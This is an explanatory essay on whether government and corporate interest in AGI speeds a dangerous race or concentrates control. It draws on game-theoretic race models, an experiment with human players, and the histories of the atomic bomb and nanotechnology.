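# Is it dangerous for alignment work when governments and large companies take an interest in AGI?

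## The worry, the reply, and how to test them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether they should want governments and large companies to take AGI seriously. Some feared that powerful institutions would race to build AGI or seize control of it once they understood what it could do, and a number of these researchers avoided politicians for that reason. Others expected governments to notice anyway and thought only governments could slow the race. As of the end of 2026, governments and the largest companies are deeply interested in AGI, so both predictions can be compared with events.

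Definitions of AGI vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, which would make people a poor standard for AGI. Interest in AI is not the same as interest in AGI. A minister who wants more chip factories, for example, may have no view on AGI. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI far more capable than the best people in almost every field. Since September 2026 the US government has also officially used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, which makes its documents easy to misread.

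Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, and to test whether they do. For instance, some researchers train models on human judgements of their output, while others study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Outreach is any deliberate effort to tell people outside the field, such as politicians, officials, executives or the public, about AGI and its risks.

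"Taking an interest" can mean at least five things. An institution can notice AGI, meaning its leaders come to think it is possible and important. It can fund research, on alignment or on making AI more capable. It can build AGI itself, regulate others who do, or seize control. A state can seize control through nationalization, by taking ownership of AI companies, or through "soft" nationalization, by directing them with contracts, orders or controls without owning them. A large company can gain similar control over a small one by buying it or by becoming an investor it depends on. The consequences differ considerably. A new builder adds a competitor, a regulator may slow every competitor down, and a seizure could leave fewer competitors than before. Much of the disagreement over outreach is about which of these a warning tends to produce.

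### The acceleration argument

The argument that warnings speed up the thing they warn against has four premises.

1. Anyone who warns about AGI has to say that it would be extremely powerful.
2. People grasp this power more easily than they grasp the danger to whoever builds it.
3. People who have grasped only the power join the development of AGI or speed it up.
4. Faster and more crowded development leaves less time and effort for alignment work.

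The first premise is hard to dispute, because someone who thinks AGI would be weak has no reason to care whether it is safe. The rest of the argument is easier to doubt.

In January 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, illustrated the middle of the argument with a story. Someone wants a friend to worry about AI. The friend has to accept that AI could become very powerful within their lifetimes, and also that building it carelessly could be dangerous. The friend finds the first idea easier and accepts it first. They conclude that the right people had better build powerful AI before the wrong people do, and set out to help build it as fast as possible. Karnofsky said he had seen something like this happen several times but gave no examples, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

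The friend in the story has adopted what Karnofsky calls the competition frame, the view that what matters most is who builds powerful AI first. The rival view, the caution frame, is that what matters most is avoiding rushed development that harms everyone, including the builders. Karnofsky had described both in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a September 2021 post on his blog, Cold Takes. The two frames often lead to opposite actions. Someone in the competition frame may push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up a company whose leaders seem wise. Someone in the caution frame would rather discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI, and build trust between the major powers.

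Karnofsky expected people to overrate competition because helping the good side beat the bad side is more stirring than preventing a shared accident, people are overconfident about who the good side is, and speeding up a favoured project can be lucrative. Misaligned AI also sounds like science fiction. He still took both competition and accidents seriously, and pointed out that prioritising one over the other does not always imply a preference for faster or slower development. A cautious person, for example, might want one country to build a long lead quickly so that it can slow down later.

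The two camps differ more in how hard they think alignment is than in temperament. If alignment is easy, the first builder gets an obedient and enormously useful machine, so it matters a great deal who that builder is. It matters much less if alignment is very hard, because the machine then obeys nobody. Cold Takes cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%.

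Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubted that the danger is so much harder to convey. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022) pointed out that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys already gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, and that she had never had trouble discussing the risk with strangers, including taxi drivers and a make-up artist. The conversations are anecdotes, and the surveys cover people who mostly went on doing machine-learning research. Her later essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026), identifies a narrower difficulty, which is that people confuse the fact that others are racing with the claim that racing is in their interest. She imagines cities that each haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether treasure or soldiers are inside. People seem to accept readily that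 AI is dangerous but find it harder to keep in mind that the danger falls on the winner too, and that difficulty is enough to support the acceleration argument.

Officials may race to build AGI even if they understand the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If that is common, explaining the danger better will not be enough to make outreach safe.

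Commercial pressure can lead developers in a race to neglect alignment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful one, and countries face a similar choice when they think others are not taking comparable measures. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Stuart Armstrong and colleagues with using formal models to show how the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition does not always reduce safety and that its effects need to be established in each setting. Grace lists reasons why speed might help. Alignment research may go better with more advanced systems to study, in which case a year of delay is worth more late than early, and steady progress makes it harder for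 one party to pull far ahead. She found these reasons plausible but far from decisive.

### Attention hazards

One objection to this is that repeating what anyone could already read should do no harm. The idea of AGI was never secret, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence was a bestseller in 2014.

Bostrom had answered the general question three years before the book, in *Information Hazards* (2011). The paper defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An attention hazard is the special case in which merely drawing attention to a potent idea increases the risk, even though the idea is already known. Someone looking for a way to do harm has countless options and little idea which would work. When experts worry publicly about one of them, they shorten the search by signaling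 that it is promising.

Al-Qaeda is an unusually well-documented example. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote to the head of its military committee about biological weapons. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduce the message in *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, which the Combating Terrorism Center published in 2009. Al-Zawahiri wrote that, despite the extreme danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning that they were simple to make. Al-Qaeda started a small programme the next month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist failed to obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease.

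Even banning a technology can attract interest in it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recount in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that when Western powers publicly renounced germ warfare in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and developed its own.

The comparison with AGI is imperfect. Al-Qaeda wanted to kill people, so nothing good could come of its interest in anthrax. A government that takes an interest in AGI might build it, but it might also help by regulating AGI or paying for alignment work.

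### The control argument

A second worry is about who ends up in charge, and it would stand even if outreach had no effect on how fast AGI is developed. An institution that comes to believe in AGI will see that whoever directs it may gain a large and lasting advantage, which is a reason to take over the work and keep others out. Once in charge, the institution may be unaccountable, with no court, legislature, electorate or board able to effectively check its power over AGI.

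Cold Takes describes an extreme version of the worry, in which a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to entrench itself permanently. When asked which governments would be least likely to use such technology to entrench one group, Karnofsky could not name any that he felt great about. Milder developments can lead to the same outcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will promote secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy also prevents parliaments from overseeing these projects.

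Success in alignment does not reduce this risk and probably increases it, because an AI that reliably does what its operators intend is more useful to a small group that wants to keep power. So a researcher who is optimistic about alignment can dismiss much of the acceleration argument and still have good reason to fear that such a group will use AI to keep power.

If governments stay away, the companies that build AGI control it, and outsiders have limited means of checking them too. In a democracy, voters can at least remove the government, which they can't do with a chief executive. So the control argument counts against outreach only if the institution that takes over is less accountable than the developer that would otherwise be in charge, which depends on the country and the company.

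### The case for engagement

People who favour talking to governments and large companies argue that these institutions will notice AGI anyway, that only they can enforce limits on it, and that others will advise them if safety researchers stay silent.

Research on hazardous information gives some support to the claim about noticing. Lewis and colleagues argue that easily discovered information can circulate widely when the possible misusers are few and highly sophisticated, because they probably have it already or will soon find it. Publicising even an easy idea is risky, however, if misusers are numerous and unskilled. They were writing about biology, but major governments and the largest technology companies resemble the few, sophisticated misusers. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who discovers the concealment infers that the idea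 is valuable.

But people who are able to notice a valuable idea may still overlook it for years. Alexander Fleming observed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, and Grace recounts that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. A warning that gets a government involved five years early therefore matters, even if that government would have done so eventually. Grace argues that even a year or two of delay is worth having, because research continues, relations between states shift and public opinion can turn quickly.

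The case seems stronger on enforcement. A company that slows down alone loses customers, whereas a state can bind every developer on its territory at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence that voluntary measures work over the long term. Officials also do not need to understand AI deeply to slow it. Grace argues that ill-informed regulators obstruct things every day, usually without meaning to, because holding up an activity takes far less knowledge than making it run well. State power helps only if officials choose to restrain AI rather than build it, and a state's rules do not bind developers abroad, who may be the rivals its officials fear.

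The claim about other advisers turns the acceleration argument into a reason for safety researchers to speak. If they say nothing, ministers will still hear from others, including companies that sell AI and strategists whose main concern is a foreign rival. These advisers have every reason to describe AI's power and little reason to dwell on its danger to whoever builds it, so silence could produce the half-understanding that the researchers were trying to avoid. Karnofsky himself rejected the view that efforts to raise awareness had done more harm than good. He wanted people to explain how an AI could turn on those who made it, instead of repeating that AI is important or dangerous.

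### Four questions for each case

None of these arguments can be settled in the abstract, because each rests on a guess about how institutions behave. Four questions make the guesses testable:

- Did the interest speed up development?
- Who gained control, and to whom do they answer?
- What happened to alignment work?
- Would it have happened without the warnings?

A test of whether an institution's interest sped up AGI development should weigh new competitors, new money and earlier deadlines against any delays the institution imposed. Announcements are weak evidence, since a government can declare a race without spending anything on it.

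Formal ownership only partly shows who controls a project. A company may remain private while a ministry decides what it can release. It also matters who can stop or redirect the project, and whether a court, legislature, electorate or board can overrule them in practice.

Alignment work needs money, staff, time before a release, access to the most capable models and the freedom to report bad news. Some of these can increase while others decrease. For example, a state might double the budget for alignment research but halve the time available to do it. Counting grants would show the extra funding but not the lost time.

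The hardest question is what would have happened otherwise, as the al-Qaeda case shows. The evidence there is about as strong as such evidence can be, because before the programme began, one of its founders named American warnings as the cause in a private message. Yet George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both accounts could be partly right, since the Tokyo attack may also have encouraged the American warnings. The same problem arises with AGI, because every visible advance in AI gives researchers a reason to warn and governments a reason to act. A minister who funds a project a month after hearing a warning may have been reacting to the latest model, so timing alone can't show which was the cause. A decision-maker's own account from the time is better evidence, and so is a comparison with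 a similar institution that never heard the warning.

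## What models and experiments say about adding competitors

The last premise of the acceleration argument is that a more crowded race is worse for alignment work. This is hard to test against history because new competitors usually arrive with new money and new technology. Researchers have therefore built simplified races in which they can change only the number of competitors. Most of these models support the premise, but the size of the effect varies a great deal, and in some circumstances an extra competitor makes the race safer.

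### A race decided by skill and corner-cutting

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a fixed maximum. Each team then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Whatever precautions the losers took, the probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

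A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on "enmity". At enmity 0 a team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, that enmity is 1, and that the most capable team leads the second by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.2. The runner-up would do so, because it would then have almost a 20% chance of success, and it gets nothing if it loses. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety level to 0.3, so that the runner-up could not win even with no precautions at all.

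When enmity is lower, the runner-up places more value on a rival's success. At enmity 0.5, it values a rival's success half as much as its own, and the same leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up would have to drop to 0.3 to win, and a 30% chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 60% chance of the leader's. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

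Extra teams raise the risk of disaster by shrinking the best team's lead over the second-best. When capability runs from 0 to 1, the average lead among n teams is 1/(n+1). At full enmity, the leading team's safety equals its lead, so the average risk of disaster is n/(n+1), or two thirds for two teams and three quarters for three. If capability instead runs from 0 to 4, skill matters more relative to corner-cutting. Many leading teams are then far enough ahead to be completely safe, and the average risk falls to about 23% for two teams and 32% for three.

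The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also cover teams that know less. At full enmity they give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Capability range | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 0 to 1 | 67% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 0 to 1 | 67% | 75% |
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0 to 4 | 0% | 0% |
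| Only its own capability | 0 to 4 | 8% | 11% |
| Every team's capability | 0 to 4 | 23% | 32% |

Adding a third team usually raises the risk, but the number of teams is not the strongest influence. With full information, widening the capability range from 1 to 4 cuts the two-team risk by 44 percentage points, while a third team adds only 8 or 9. Enmity also matters a lot. Three teams with enmity 0.5 and capability between 0 and 1 run a 53% risk, compared with 67% for two bitter enemies. So a warning could make the race more dangerous, even if it attracted no new builders, by convincing governments that a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

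However, adding teams lowers the risk if each team knows only its own capability and the range of capabilities is wide. With capability between 0 and 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.7% with three. Only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

### When knowing the rivals makes things worse

Surprisingly, the table shows that knowledge of capabilities never lowers the risk and often raises it. A team that knows only its own capability takes chances when it is weak, but it can then win only if all its rivals are weak too, which seldom happens when the range of capabilities is wide. A team that knows everyone's capability takes chances whenever the runner-up is close behind, however capable both are, and this is much more common than all the teams being weak. Armstrong and colleagues call this effect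 of knowledge an information hazard, in Bostrom's sense.

The result depends on enmity. With two teams, capability between 0 and 1, and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 42% when teams have full information and 56% when each team knows only its own capability.

It also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Its "decisiveness" setting controls how reliably a lead turns into victory. At a decisiveness of 1, a state that outscores its rival by 0.5 wins about 62% of the time. At 6, it wins about 95% of the time. Openness has two opposing effects in this model. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply if they learn they are nearly level. The second effect is stronger only when a small lead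 almost guarantees victory. In the paper's main illustration, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge at a decisiveness of about 6.

The paper gives the missile race of the 1950s as an example of secrecy doing harm. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed its country was far behind, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik is the paper's example of openness doing harm. The Soviet launch was public, the Americans were only about four months behind, and the US government promptly put speed first. These cases illustrate the paper's model more than they test it, because they were chosen to fit its categories.

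For AGI, this means that the effect of a government's interest could depend on what the government learns. It may rush to build AGI if it hears that a rival is close, or if it wrongly believes that the rival is far ahead.

### People playing the race game

All of this assumes that competitors calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people do. The study recruited 471 participants online and analysed data from 338. Most of the others had timed out or failed a comprehension test. Each participant ran an imaginary company racing against one other. In every round, both chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each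 one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, but risked losing everything. That risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Participants chose Unsafe about 58% of the time. The share was 64% in the group with a 10% maximum and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that the 90% group would play more safely than the 60% group, but it did not. Participants' general taste for gambling did not predict their choices either.

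The rival's last move best predicted whether a player would choose Unsafe. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had just played Unsafe. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind goes with more Unsafe play, is weaker. The pattern appeared only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and it was statistically significant only in an analysis that also accounted for each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, the players who were ahead took slightly more risks, but not significantly so. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions failed, so a second experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them.

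The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of adding competitors. Every race had two players, so the results can't show how people behave with two rivals or with none. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, while the disaster that worries alignment researchers would hurt everyone. The experiment does suggest that players become careless by imitating careless rivals. If companies and states do the same, how carefully a newcomer acts may matter more than the fact that it joined the race.

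*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of players, but the players were AI language models. In races with three to five competitors, the effect of group size varied across models, with no common direction. Some models could state the rules but failed to track the state of the game, so their choices are a doubtful guide to how others would choose.

### A race between AI companies, with numbers

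*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, applies the same reasoning to AI companies. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, and a lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

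A worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes that three labs racing at full speed would finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. It provides no evidence for these figures, but uses them to calculate what the same labs would do under other arrangements. If a rule set the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would stretch to 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the risk would still be 47%.

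In this model, labs race because each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds, and because each can take the prize from the others by arriving sooner. Gan finds that the prize accounts for most of the difference when the full-speed risk is 75%, and for a little under half on average when the risk is 25%.

The number of labs has a large effect at first and then none:

| Labs racing | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
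|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

On these figures, a new lab adds the most danger when there are few labs. A fifth lab adds none, because four are already racing as fast as the model allows. The table is based on the assumption that extra labs add danger only by making labs race faster. If each lab also brings a fixed danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rose with the number of labs, from one to five, in every case Gan calculated.

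The results depend heavily on how dangerous AI is to begin with. At a full-speed risk of 25%, a common rule would reduce the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race. The median answers in the surveys Grace cited are below that threshold, although they do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

Delay also helps in the model only because safety knowledge grows month by month, and half of the normal rate of growth needs no dedicated computing power. If safety knowledge didn't grow over time, extra months would only add exposure to danger, and labs wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan's figures are also based on the assumption that safety research gets no faster as AI advances, which leaves out Grace's point that researchers would have better systems to study.

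### When the newcomer is a state

A government that takes an interest in AGI could merge several developers into one project, as some proposals recommend, instead of adding another team. In the Armstrong model, going from three teams to two lowers the risk from 75% to 67% when capability runs from 0 to 1. But the merger could replace commercial rivals with hostile national projects. If enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1, the risk would rise from 53% to 67%, even with two teams instead of three.

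*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed as the number of firms grows. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not. However, a government project that put safety before speed could encourage private competitors to be more careful too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work. This assumes that the government puts safety first, and the people who feared outreach doubted that governments would.

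In the same model, government money that gives each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also reduce the risk if there are few firms, because they can afford more safety as well as more speed, but it increases the risk if there are many.

A newcomer that is far behind may do little harm for a while. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models rivalry between states and finds that a lagging state that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

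The models generally assume that every competitor understands the danger, whereas the acceleration argument is about newcomers who understand only the power of AGI. In the Armstrong model, a runner-up that saw no danger would drop every precaution, and the leader could stay ahead only by keeping its safety no higher than its lead. Bitter enemies do this even when both understand the danger. Milder rivals can normally be safer, but not if the runner-up is ignorant of the danger. For example, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 would have to cut its safety from 0.6 to 0.3. An ignorant team that was itself in the lead would have no reason to take any precautions.

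*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that understanding the danger would not be enough to stop anyone. A catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower equally, so it gives neither a reason to prefer following, and each races for fear of coming second. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, are more hopeful about two firms that can each stop for good. Past a certain point, a firm left racing alone would rather stop than risk the profits it already has. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, either can stop knowing that its rival will follow. The two papers differ over whether holding back makes disaster less likely, since it achieves little unless the rival responds by holding back too.

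In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), whether two firms race also depends on the level of danger. When the hazard is low, they can settle into racing but not into a lasting joint slowdown. When it is high, they can pace themselves, and full-speed racing is no longer stable. In between, either outcome is possible. This somewhat supports outreach that explains the danger, because officials who underestimate the hazard will think the low-hazard case applies.

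The Armstrong model also assumes that safety always reduces speed, subtracting one directly from the other, but some alignment work makes a product better. For example, customers prefer a model trained to follow instructions. Where safety and usefulness coincide, a team gains little by skimping on safety. A wide capability range represents this case in the model, and the two-team risk is then nearer 23% than 67%. The overlap may not extend to the most important precautions, such as holding back a finished model for months of testing. Safer technology can also tempt developers to hurry. When Gan made safety research more productive, labs raced faster, which cancelled roughly a quarter to a third of the gain.

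A regulator could change the payoffs directly, but the design of the rule matters more than its existence. If one of Gan's three labs alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement the same rule would bring if it bound all three. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits from September 2026. The accord, whose title uses "super intelligence" in the government's broad sense, sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Audits might still help by increasing safety work. But if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs would put the other 75% into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Combining the same safety share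 with a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4%.

Binding rules need inspectors who can catch cheating quickly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, and they certainly will if neither trusts the other to be rational. Gan's figures cover only labs within one country, where a single government could do the inspecting.

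## Two earlier cases: the atomic bomb and nanotechnology

The models of racing start with competitors who already want the technology. They leave out how a government first comes to want it, which is the step that outreach is supposed to cause, and what then happens to the scientists who raised the subject. Two historical cases offer some evidence on both. In 1939 physicists warned the US government about the atomic bomb, and within six years the government had built and used one. From 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler publicised the promise and dangers of what he called nanotechnology, and the government later spent billions of dollars on other research with the same name.

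### From a letter to a bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. If a neutron split an atom and the atom released two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the energy would multiply explosively. Szilárd realised this might make a weapon and kept the idea secret for almost six years. He assigned his patent to the British Admiralty so it would stay unpublished.

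Secrecy failed when other scientists found a suitable element. In December 1938 German chemists discovered that neutrons could split uranium. Szilárd asked physicists in the United States and France not to publish their measurements of how many neutrons this released, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs in the spring of 1939. In April two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German War Office about the prospect of a nuclear explosive.

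Szilárd then helped write a letter, dated 2 August 1939 and signed by Albert Einstein, to warn President Franklin Roosevelt. They explained that extremely powerful bombs might be made from uranium and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it had seized. They wanted an official to keep in touch with the physicists and help find uranium and money for experiments, but they did not ask for a crash programme.

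Roosevelt appointed a committee in October 1939, which provided only $6,000 at first. American work moved slowly for most of the next two years, while British work sped up. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of a rare form of uranium, not the tonnes that others had assumed. A British government committee concluded in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and passed its findings to Washington. Roosevelt approved a serious effort on 9 October 1941, after his science adviser Vannevar Bush briefed him on the British conclusions. The army took charge in 1942, and the work became the Manhattan Project. In its most expensive year it cost about 0.4% of US GDP.

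Germany had stopped pursuing a bomb by then. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield gives three reasons for the decision, made in June 1942. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The armaments industry needed the materials and workers for other things. And Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The Allies knew none of this, so most of the Manhattan Project's growth came after Germany had given up.

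The physicists who had raised the alarm had little say in what followed. The army refused Einstein a security clearance in 1940, and he never worked on the bomb. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, kept scientists out of many decisions about targets and use. In the autumn of 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb to deter, and resigned. According to Belfield, who relies here on the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for this reason, and kept quiet about it under threat of deportation. One reader replied that the other scientists at Los Alamos had joined to beat Germany and could have worked out from what they knew that there was no German bomb, but they stayed.

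In July 1945 Szilárd and about 70 other scientists petitioned President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan first refused to surrender, and to make the decision himself. The petition never reached him. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. In 1949 several of the leading bomb physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, opposed developing the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled them, and the scientists kept working for the programme.

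So the government took control, as the control argument predicts, but it is less clear whether that control was accountable. Although a president was in charge, few members of Congress knew what they were paying for, voters knew nothing, and Truman learned the details only after he took office in April 1945.

### How much the warning sped things up

Belfield argues that the race was a mistake. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all lacked a serious bomb programme during the war. He thinks the United States would not have made such an effort then if leading physicists had not called for it and volunteered to do the work. In peacetime, politicians would have found the cost hard to justify. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but it had relied heavily on spying on the Manhattan Project. The physicists may therefore have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade.

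A delay could also have changed the circumstances in which nuclear weapons first appeared. Nobody would have used them on Japan, and they might have come after Joseph Stalin died in March 1953. His distrust had helped defeat early proposals for international control. Belfield presents this part of the argument as speculation, and it is hard to treat it as more.

One objection is that the fear was reasonable in 1939. Germans had discovered fission, Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, and Hitler was about to start a war. Even a modest chance of a Nazi bomb justified spending a great deal of money to prevent one. When a reader raised this objection and accused Belfield of hindsight, he largely agreed. He thinks the scientists were arguably right to begin, but that better information would have been valuable in 1942, and he criticizes the project for not stopping when that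 information came in 1944. On this view, Szilárd's mistake, if he made one, was to assume that he could get the government to stop if the danger passed.

The estimate of a decade is harder to defend, at least as a measure of the letter's effect. More than two years passed between the letter and Roosevelt's approval, and the British findings did more than the letter to end the delay. If Szilárd had stayed silent, Roosevelt would probably still have received those findings in 1941. The basic physics was also in print. Physicists published around a hundred papers on fission in 1939 alone, and competent readers in several countries could see from them that a bomb might be possible. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on the subject, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. The secrecy had alerted him, which is the kind of backfire Bostrom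 described. A Soviet programme after the war therefore seems likely even without the Manhattan Project, though it would have been slower.

Without the Einstein letter, the bomb might have arrived at much the same time. But the British effort also began with a warning, which Frisch and Peierls sent to British officials because they too feared a German bomb. If no physicist had alerted any government, the bomb would surely have come later, though probably by less than ten years.

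The German case complicates the acceleration argument in a different way. Harteck and Groth wrote to their government more than three months before Szilárd and Einstein wrote to theirs. The German army took an interest and started research, but it did not build a bomb. Officials who understand that a technology is powerful still need spare money and workers to build it, and they must expect results in time to be useful.

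Belfield's other main example is the missile gap. In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, a panel of experts gave President Eisenhower the Gaither Report, which warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles. By the following summer, secret forecasts predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred by 1961 at the latest. The true number that year, as Emery-Xu and colleagues also recount, was four. Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force, worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there because he believed he was helping to prevent a surprise attack. The army and navy had doubted the forecasts but had little influence, and the government classified the corrected figure above top secret. The American build-up did not slow down. Belfield estimates that the scare led to large missile forces about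 five years earlier than otherwise. The experts involved already worked for the defence establishment, so outside scientists could not have prevented the scare by keeping quiet.

Another reader pointed out that Belfield had picked cases in which people overestimated a rival. People also underestimate rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four. Belfield accepted the criticism and said he had meant to show that mistaken races can happen, not that they are typical.

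### Drexler's machines

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described machines the size of molecules that could assemble almost any object by guiding atoms into place. He called them assemblers and the process molecular manufacturing. One assembler would be useless for making anything large, so assemblers would first have to copy themselves. After enough doublings, a vat of them could grow a rocket engine in less than a day. Self-copying was also dangerous, because assemblers that escaped and fed on the natural world might consume all life on Earth, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Drexler also worried that armies and oppressive governments might deliberately misuse the technology.

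He co-founded the Foresight Institute the same year to prepare society for the technology. Like those who favour engaging with governments and companies about AGI, he expected institutions to discover the technology with or without him. He argued that a ban in one place would drive the work underground or abroad, because commercial and military competition would continue. According to the Foresight Institute's own history, he proposed sealed laboratories for risky experiments, assemblers that could make only approved products, and open development by a large consortium so that nobody would suspect a secret weapon.

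According to the acceleration argument, warnings about a technology must advertise its power, and these did. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a 1991 book by the Foresight Institute's founders, describes a scenario in which planners in friendly great powers discover that whoever pulls ahead could safely disarm everyone else. A general might have read that as a reason to hurry. But when the Pentagon invested in nanotechnology, its best-known project was a $50 million institute at MIT that worked on lighter, stronger clothing and equipment for soldiers.

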